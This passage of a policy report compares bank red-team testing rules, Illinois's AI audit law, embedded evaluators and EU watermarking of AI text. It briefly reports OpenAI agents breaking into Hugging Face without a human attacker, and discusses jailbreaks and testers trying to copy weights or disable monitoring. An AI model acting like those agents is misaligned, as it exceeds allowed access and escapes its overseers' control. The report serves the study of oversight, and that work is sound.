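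Finally, the ECB issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. It can refuse if, for example, the defenders found out about the test in advance, and it can make the bank repeat a test that broke the rules. The attestation gives the dates, the functions tested and whether the bank used its own staff, but the standard does not require it to mention any weaknesses found. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test does not result in a "pass or fail".

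Leaving out a pass mark is sensible, because a pass mark would give banks a reason to choose easy targets and weak attackers. The bank's regular supervisors press it to improve by assessing its repair plan and following it up. The disadvantage is that customers learn almost nothing, since a bank with two minor weaknesses and a bank with 40 serious ones can receive the same attestation.

### What British tests keep finding

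Few banks can have completed a test under the EU's new standard by December 2026, so the best published results come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. Only accredited companies may carry out the attacks, and regulators oversee the repairs.

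The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks and other financial firms, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The Bank did not publish the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Most of the weaknesses described in the 2025 report also appear in the Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) and *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024).

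| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Login details in internal files that were easy to reach | Weak passwords, some stored as plain text | Weak passwords, some in spreadsheets or open folders |
| Access rights | Poorly protected administrator accounts | Overly broad access, and administrator logins without a second check | Overly broad access, and too few limits on administrator accounts |
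| Networks | Too little separation between parts of the network | Too little separation, including between development and live systems | The same as in 2024 |
| Detection | Missing activity records, or records kept too briefly | Poorly tuned monitoring, and failure to contain attackers after spotting them | Poorly tuned monitoring |

These are basic faults for firms that regulators have been testing for over a decade. The reports do not name the firms, and each year's group may be largely new, so the faults don't show whether the tests improve the firms that undergo them. A bank that kept passwords in open files in 2023 may have stopped. But the repetition suggests that published warnings have a limited effect. The Bank of England issues these reports so that other firms can fix the same problems, yet its testers keep finding them. An AI developer might similarly read about a competitor's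 failure without checking whether it has the same weakness.

Firms' self-assessments were also more favourable than the test results. In 2025 firms rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they beat their targets in every category. The comparison is imperfect, since a bank can understand attackers well and still have weak passwords. Even so, the gap is a reason for supervisors to use attack tests as well as questionnaires.

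### Whether tested banks suffer fewer breaches

No public study seems to compare breaches at tested and untested banks. The Bank of England's reports from 2023 to 2025 don't include such a comparison. In 2023 the Bank found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated attackers during the tests. This doesn't show that testing made those firms' security mature or that they later had fewer real breaches.

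Simply comparing tested banks with untested ones would also mislead, because regulators choose the largest and most important banks, which attract more attacks. Tested banks could therefore have more breaches even if the tests helped. DORA makes a better comparison possible because it requires financial firms to report major computer incidents to their supervisors. Supervisors could choose at random which banks to test in the first year and which in the third, then compare the two groups' incidents between the two rounds of tests. Serious breaches are rare, so the study might need several testing cycles, but it would cost little because the tests and incident reports are already compulsory.

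For now, the case for these tests is that testers find real weaknesses and supervisors see that the bank plans to repair them. It is reasonable to expect fewer breaches as a result, but nobody has measured how many fewer. A lawmaker who wants to extend the duty to AI developers should present it as a well-tried way to find faults, with an unknown effect on harm.

### Testing the AI company

The bank rules would be better suited to testing an AI developer than to testing its model. Like a bank, Tallis has staff, passwords, suppliers and administrator accounts. The criminals and foreign governments that attack banks could also want Tallis's model weights, and they would probably use familiar methods to get them. In a threat-led test, the testers could try to copy the weights, disable the monitoring and reach the shutdown controls.

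DORA also secures permission for attacks on suppliers' software, the route Cathedral took into Anthropic's systems. It requires financial firms' contracts with suppliers of IT services for critical functions to include a clause obliging the suppliers to take part in the tests. If an AI law required the same clause, testers would have the suppliers' permission before they started.

Secrecy like that of the bank tests would be particularly valuable, because a secret test shows whether people respond properly to an alarm. A covert exercise before the alert of June 2026 could have shown OpenAI that its on-call staff had no rule for stopping first and investigating later. But such exercises would need careful preparation. A bank's defenders have no reason to think an intrusion is a drill, whereas staff at a developer that runs hacking tests every week could easily assume that it is and ignore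 it. Tallis would first have to register all its routine tests, so that the security team could treat anything unregistered as real.

### Testing the model

The bank rules are harder to apply to attacks on the model itself. CBEST mostly simulates state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders, whose past attacks help testers predict future ones. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker. An AI standard should not limit each test to one imagined scenario, because some of the most serious failures may have no precedent.

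The rules on experience would also exclude too many people. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so hardly anyone has spent five years attacking products like it. Anthropic's 2025 bounty deliberately included newcomers. A supervisor could require experienced network testers for the company's systems but judge model testers by their record of breaking models. Insurance and references would still be worth requiring for anyone who handles dangerous answers.

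Repairs differ even more between banks and AI developers. A bank can replace a weak password, and its testers can check that the old one no longer works. But a developer can block a reported jailbreak without removing the tendency that made it possible, which is why AISI did not expect OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 to be the last. A repair plan for a model should therefore set a target for the whole defence, such as a minimum number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, and a limit on wrongful refusals. Independent testers would then attack the repaired version with both old and new methods.

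The difference between banks and AI developers is partly one of degree. The Bank of England warns that a quick repair "often leaves underlying weaknesses unaddressed", and changing one password does little if the bank still lets staff choose weak ones. But banks have well-established remedies for the underlying problem, such as password rules and a second login check. AI developers have no remedy that reliably prevents all jailbreaks.

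AI testers can avoid some of the danger of attacking live systems, which banks have to accept because a realistic copy of an entire bank is hard to build. Tallis can run an exact copy of its chatbot and filters on separate servers, where testers can attack it without affecting the hospital's appointments. It would still need to test the monitoring and staff response on the live service.

The 60-week timetable is too slow for a model, because Tallis might replace its chatbot before the testers finished their report. DORA already requires more frequent tests alongside the large one. Firms must test all systems that support critical functions at least yearly, and clearing houses and securities depositories must look for vulnerabilities before they deploy new software. An AI law could likewise require a short outside attack on each major model before release and a covert test of the whole company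 every three years.

Cost is a weak reason to exempt the largest developers from the company-wide test. The ECB gives expense as a reason for the three-year interval, but the smallest permitted outside team, three people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, would spend 1,440 hours on the attack. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty spent more than twice as many hours in total trying to break a single set of filters. A shortage of qualified testers could be a bigger obstacle, particularly if banks and AI developers had to hire the same testing companies.

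## Illinois's audit law and the assessors inside AI companies

Illinois is the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety planning, which largely means checking whether it has followed its own plan. The Act does not require developers to let anyone attack a model or the company that runs it, whereas European banks undergo simulated attacks.

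According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a safety plan or an audit until 2028.

### What the auditor examines

A company needs an audit if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because all revenue counts, an established company can't avoid an audit on the grounds that its newest model hasn't earned anything yet, though it might under H.R. 9917. The computing threshold leaves a larger gap. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed below 10^26, so an auditor has no reason under the Act to examine them.

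Each covered developer must publish a safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The plan describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and protections. The plan covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would not cover the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

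The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Under the Act's text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks, public reports and statements about risk, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported safety incidents on time or protected whistleblowers, which are duties in other sections. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

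Such an audit might have helped before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's safety plan had promised to monitor every agent, an auditor reading the records that spring could have noticed that the hacking tests were left out of the monitoring. The auditor probably could not have learned from the records how on-call staff would respond to an alert.

### Why it is not an attack test

The Act comes closest to requiring outside testing in the fifth subject of the safety plan, where the developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its protections. The developer does not have to let third parties run attack tests, and the wording arguably allows it to explain that it seldom uses them.

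The Act requires developers to comply with their own plans, so each promise a developer adds gives it another way to break the law. Suppose Tallis promises in its plan that outsiders will spend 200 hours attacking each major version of its chatbot before release. The auditor would look for the contract and the test records, and the state could fine Tallis if the test never happened. If Tallis promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate, a few telephone calls might be enough to comply.

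Publicity partly counteracts this. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, a developer must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, so a journalist could notice if they were not involved at all.

The fines are small. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue. A public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt the company more than the fine.

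### Independence and publication

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Within those limits, Tallis chooses its auditor, negotiates the price and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. The Act doesn't require auditors to be licensed, limit how many years Tallis can keep the same auditor, or stop an auditor's employee from taking a job at Tallis the month after an audit.

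The auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work. Tallis can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An earlier federal bill, the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrowed much of this language but also gave auditors access to personnel and systems. Without that access, an auditor depends on what the company wrote down.

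Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by state officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. As written, though, a developer could redact an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, and the officials who might object would see only the redacted copy.

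### How other laws and bills compare

The EU's AI Act is stricter about testing. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, though providers can use their own staff for the attacks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

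The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal as long as evaluators are scarce.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be optional, and a certified developer would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest, but would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

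S10373, a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, would add a yearly check by an outside verifier to the state's existing transparency law. Like the Illinois audit, the check would assess whether the developer followed its own plan. The verifier would also report where the plan was too vague to check, whether the redactions were justified, and whether the company's public statements matched the findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. These provisions improve on Illinois's law, but S10373 doesn't require attack testing either.

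In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required someone to judge whether a safety plan was good enough, a step both states avoided. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether their protections were adequate. The bill defined adequate to mean that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is hard to measure, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about it.

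*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Its sponsors had announced their plan two weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

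| Law or proposal | Who examines | What they examine | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A private auditor | Compliance with the developer's plan and related duties | A fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | The provider's staff or outsiders | The model, including by attacking it | A fine or restrictions on the model |
| New York S10373 (bill) | A private verifier | Compliance with the developer's plan, its redactions and its statements | A fine |
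| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Independent verification organisations | Frontier models, in evaluations the regulator sets up | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Models awaiting approval | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

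An evaluation can test capabilities without testing safeguards, so the federal proposals would lead to attack tests only if Congress or the new regulator specified them. SAFE comes closest to what a strong testing law needs, but most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment.

### The assessors companies have let in

Some developers have given outsiders more access than Illinois will require. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

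OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organisations. The others are Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire, a company that studies their inner workings. Each of the four works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

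An embedded assessor can see things that a yearly auditor would miss. Outside testers who receive only finished products would never have seen the research prototype behind the July break-in. An embedded assessor might have heard that agents were exchanging messages in May and asked what the security team thought of it. It is unclear whether the assessor would have been any better than OpenAI's own staff at recognising the danger.

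A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, but METR's access to Anthropic depends on an agreement between the two. METR has testified that evaluators face "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories. An assessor may worry that a harsh report will lead to a narrower scope in the next agreement, and may soften its wording even if the company has made no threat or request. Readers of the published report would have no way to tell that this had happened.

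A company needs to be able to redact a working jailbreak or a customer's name, but a right to redact anything "confidential" could also let it hide that managers ignored a warning. The narrower right that Anthropic reserves is better for this reason. Delaying disclosure for a few weeks to repair a weakness is sensible, but delaying it until after a product launch would keep the finding from customers when they most need it.

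Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have also promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the first Illinois audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on the last day.

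In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) in September called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas under discussion and argued that legislation was needed to require every company to have them.

### The argument for compulsory outside testing

An AI developer has reasons to stop testing once it feels reasonably comfortable. Finding a serious flaw before release can delay the product, require filters that annoy customers, and create a record that the developer knew about the danger. If nobody finds the flaw, much of the harm will fall on other people.

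Developers can reply that a public failure hurts them too, and that Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its filters and published even the embarrassing results. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about companies that attract less scrutiny. The developer of Grok 4.5 may have tested too lightly to find the $58 jailbreak that FAR.AI found, or it may have known about the problem and released the model anyway. In either case, concern for its reputation had not produced strong safeguards.

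The argument also depends on outsiders finding faults that insiders miss, and there is decent evidence that they do. AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, although OpenAI had its own red-teamers. Sceptics can answer that any extra week of attacks finds faults, whoever carries them out, and that a developer's staff know the system better. No published experiment seems to have given insiders and outsiders equal time and access, so some of the outsiders' apparent advantage may come from the extra hours.

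Outside testers don't need to be better than staff to be useful, however. Suppose Tallis's own team misses 30% of serious flaws and an outside team misses 40%. If the flaws one team misses are unrelated to those the other misses, only 12% will escape both teams (0.3 × 0.4). If the outsiders miss every flaw that the staff miss, 30% will still go undetected and Tallis will have wasted its money. Outside testing is most useful when the testers have different training and methods from the developer's staff, so a law that let a company hire its former employees as testers would lose much of the benefit.

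The remaining premise is that the public can't rely on what developers report about themselves. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), argues that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, so audits must be mandatory and independent. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models and so has an interest in the outcome.

A company can mislead the public about its model's safety without lying, because it chooses which version to test, how long the attackers get and what counts as a success. OpenAI's own refusal figures for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, may be accurate without showing how hard the model is to break. A developer might object that lying is already illegal. SB 315 itself bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California is suing OpenAI for allegedly deceiving the public about its safeguards. But a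 ban on false statements doesn't require a company to run tests it has skipped.

These premises make a good case for outside testing. Whether it should be compulsory depends on what developers would do without a law, and the two that have admitted embedded assessors would probably continue to do so for a while. The law would matter more for developers that have admitted no one, or if a cooperative developer changed its mind. Reports that AISI would lose access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models, while both companies were welcoming assessors they had chosen, suggest that voluntary access can end quickly.

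### Scarce testers, delay and cost

There may not be enough qualified assessors. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a law that made every developer hire a similar assessor would send them all to the same few organisations. The total workload could be modest. If six companies each released four major models a year, and each release needed five testers for four weeks, the work would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about 11 people working full time. But an expert in biological weapons can't stand in for an expert in breaking into networks, and several companies may want to release models in the same month.

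The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be quicker and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, favours a private market. He argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers held accountable for real-world outcomes would do better. With so few customers, though, there may be little competition. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

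Compulsory testing would also delay some releases. Having outsiders work alongside the developer's own testers would avoid most of the delay, but not all of it, because developers keep changing their safeguards until the last moment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A law should give testers a few days with the version that customers will receive. It should also exempt urgent repairs, so that a developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak can block it without waiting for an inspector.

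Testers who break a model hold dangerous material, such as a working attack method or the answers it produced, and a careless tester could leak it. The on-site reading and limits on copying that Illinois allows would reduce that risk but make it harder for an auditor to prove a finding later. For attack tests, a better compromise would be to keep the evidence on a secure system that the regulator can inspect, and to publish how long the testers worked, what access they had and how many attacks succeeded, without describing the methods. The regulator would need the full report. Under the July FRONTIER text, verifiers would have sent each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have edited it first.

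The cost to small companies is a weaker objection than it sounds, at least for the laws discussed here. A $1 million test would cost any company covered by SB 315 at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The harder problem is that SB 315 exempts small companies even if their models are dangerous. The July FRONTIER bill had a more sensible lower tier, which covered developers with just over $50 million in revenue across three years if they had also spent at least $1 billion on AI. A new laboratory with rich investors would be covered sooner under that tier, but one with no revenue would still be exempt.

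The most serious practical objection is that audits can become box-ticking, and it applies especially to Illinois. An auditor can certify that a company followed a bad plan, much as Knight Capital's compliance staff approved inadequate controls. The risk of lawsuits makes this worse. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators' investigations and become evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A company with that advice in mind will want the report to contain as little as possible that could be used against it.

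An attack test is harder to reduce to paperwork because the result depends on whether testers get past the safeguards. A developer can still weaken the test by hiring mediocre testers, giving them only three days or excluding its most vulnerable product. The European bank rules address this by having the supervisor approve the scope and vet the testers. An AI law that required attack tests without those powers would probably produce many results that make products look safer than they are.

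### Who should choose the examiner

None of these safeguards fully removes the conflict of interest created when the company being examined selects and pays the examiner. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. New York's bill would let the state accredit verifiers, withdraw accreditation and temporarily bar their employees from moving to a developer. This would exclude the worst firms, but a developer could still choose the most lenient accredited verifier.

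To deter leniency, the July FRONTIER bill would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer then failed to make. The idea is attractive, but because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier might collect fees for ten years before an accident exposed it, long after a strict verifier would have lost its customers.

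Under an idea being discussed in California, the state would assign evaluators to developers. Tallis would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose a qualified team, perhaps at random, after checking for conflicts of interest. Tallis could object to a team that also worked for a competitor, but couldn't reject one for being harsh. A team that expected its next assignment from the state would have little to gain by pleasing Tallis.

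This would move some of the pressure to the state. An official who disliked a company could send it the most hostile team every time, which is a good reason to assign teams at random and publish the results. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies might prefer lenient teams. The state would also need staff who can recognise a good tester. Developers might be more guarded with strangers than they are with METR, so the law would have to specify access to people, systems and unreleased models instead of relying on developers' goodwill.

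Under the Act, large developers already pay the state their share of the cost of administering it, and the legislature could extend that charge to cover assigned evaluators. The legislature would also have to require developers to let the evaluators attack their models, because an independent evaluator who may only compare a company's conduct with the company's own plan can't report that the plan is too weak.

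## Europe's marking duty and the watermark in Claude's text

Claude models released since August 2026 leave a hidden statistical pattern in the text they write because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mark AI output. The pattern is present wherever Anthropic offers these models, not only in Europe.

Article 50(2) requires developers whose systems generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as is feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

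Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose the use of AI in two kinds of content. One is deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The other is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers must give the notice by the time people first see or hear the content.

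Suppose the newspaper illustrates an article about floods with a realistic Tallis picture of an existing street under water. Tallis must put a machine-readable mark in the picture, and the newspaper must tell readers that AI made it. If Tallis's chatbot also wrote the article, Tallis must mark the text, but the newspaper needs no label if someone reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception covers only text, so the newspaper must label the picture even if an editor approved it. In an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits.

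Developers also have exceptions for tools that only assist with standard editing, tools that don't substantially alter the user's input, and systems for detecting or prosecuting crime, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's briefing *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. The European Commission's guidelines, as described in its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, also exclude source code, short strings of numbers or letters, and output that passes only between machines. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's briefing *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duty began.

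Systems that went on the EU market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. A July amendment to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December, the law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Nobody has to mark content that was already circulating before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach the same maximum as for the Act's testing duty, according to figures from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

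### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 doesn't name a marking technique, but a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 does. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Developers that sign the code can rely on it to comply. Others may comply in a different way, but they must show that their measures are adequate, and authorities in different countries will judge those measures separately.

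*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the view that in most cases no single technique yet meets all the Act's standards. Signatories must therefore attach signed, time-stamped metadata to a file and put an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. A PDF or Word document needs both, but plain text in a chat or on a web page needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata.

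Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs no watermark. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The code's drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

Signatories must provide a free detector, since a mark is of little use without one. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its detector is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, researchers and schools always get free access. For plain text, a company may restrict its watermark detector to verified users like these, because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared way of sending queries. A newspaper could then check a suspicious picture without trying every company's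 detector.

The code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Signatories must measure their error rates, but they can use their own tests until authorities recognise common ones. Two companies could therefore both report high reliability even if their results can't be compared.

The code offers deployers free icons that combine "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons with such words better than icons without them. A deployer can design its own label instead, but people must be able to see it without clicking on anything. An audio deepfake normally needs a spoken notice at the start.

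About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission later listed 95 signatories to the developers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the deployers' section, including Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Some organisations signed both.

### How a text watermark works

Text has less room for a hidden pattern than a picture does because readers can see every letter. Text watermarks therefore rely on the model's choice of words.

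*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the following scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed that year. It is included as an illustration, and Claude uses a different method.

1. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.
2. A program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
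3. The generator divides the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division changes at every step, so no word is favoured throughout the text.
4. The program adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
5. The model picks the next token at random, using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again.

The size of the bonus determines how far the model leans. Models convert scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the bonus multiplies the odds of a favoured token by e^δ. If the favoured half had a total probability of *p* before the bonus, its new probability is:

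*p* × e^δ ÷ (*p* × e^δ + 1 − *p*)

If δ is 0.62, e^δ is about 1.86. When the two halves are equally likely, the bonus raises the favoured half's probability, *p*, from 50% to 65%. When the only sensible next word is in the unfavoured half and *p* is just 0.1%, the bonus raises *p* to about 0.19%, so the model still nearly always writes the right word. The pattern therefore builds up where several next words would work, and hardly appears in sums, names and quotations.

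### Testing a text for the mark

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recreates the two halves at each step and counts how many tokens came from the favoured one. Someone writing without the key would land in the favoured half about half the time. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *s* are favoured, the test score is:

*z* = (*s* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured:

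*z* = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by luck. With the same 65% share in only 50 tokens, the average count is 32.5:

*z* = (32.5 − 25) ÷ √12.5 ≈ 2.1

About one unmarked text in 60 would reach that score. If a university checked 6,000 student answers of 50 tokens each, all written without AI, and used the lower score as its cut-off, it would wrongly flag about 100. With 200-token answers and the higher cut-off, it would probably flag none. The code's exemption for short texts is therefore sensible.

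These error rates are slightly too low. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that *z*-scores lead to more false positives in practice than expected. One reason is that the formula uses a smooth curve to approximate a count of whole tokens. An exact calculation for 130 out of 200 tokens gives a false positive rate of about one in 75,000. Repetition can cause larger errors. If a text repeats a phrase ten times, the same tokens land in the same halves each time, so the detector counts one coincidence ten times.

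Editing weakens the pattern. Suppose the division depends on one preceding token, and a copy editor replaces one token in five at random. A token still provides evidence only if it and the token before it both survive, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The favoured share falls from 65% to about 60%. For a 200-token text, *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.7, a score that about one in 300 unmarked texts would reach. A 1,000-token text edited at the same rate would still score about 6, so editing is much less likely to accidentally erase the mark in a longer text.

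Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) write in *Watermarking* that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove the watermark. They propose certifying a watermark before release and recalibrating it afterwards, without promising that it will survive every attempt.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The published method does not change the model's scores. It draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding words determine whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1, and a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0. The program settles ties at random.

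Suppose a tournament has a single round with two candidates, and the model is describing the weather and is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". The key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. Half the time the two draws differ and "overcast" wins. A quarter of the time both draws are "overcast", so the word appears 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the key might favour "grey" by the same margin or score them equally. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original 50%. If only one word makes sense, the candidates are all the same and the tournament has no effect.

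The watermark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. Anthropic can use it only to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text. The watermark's absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and Anthropic can't use it to identify text from another company's model, which would have a different key.

Anthropic reports that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. Jonas Geiping, a watermark researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark but doesn't always, and that removing one from a long document takes more than a light edit.

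When Claude translates a person's article, it chooses every word, so the translation is watermarked. If someone then translates that text into another language without Claude, the watermark can disappear. When Claude only corrects spelling and punctuation, it may choose too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Code also contains less of the watermark than ordinary prose, because changing a term could break the program.

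By early December Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released long before the law applied. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that in six of the older models the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes certain settings. Anyone can check the signed metadata on Claude's image files with a free tool. The text detector is available in private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the Act. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

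Anthropic's two documents give no error rate and no minimum text length for a reliable result. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that when no independent party can check a company's assurances, it is rational for users to assume the worst.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026), an outsider, tried to detect the watermark in Claude's text without the key. A keyed watermark should tilt the choice of word in the same direction whenever the same text comes just before it, so Desyatirikov asked Claude thousands of times to write a phrase ending in a number and then add one of four fruits at random. Ten versions of an earlier published test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic said the model had one.

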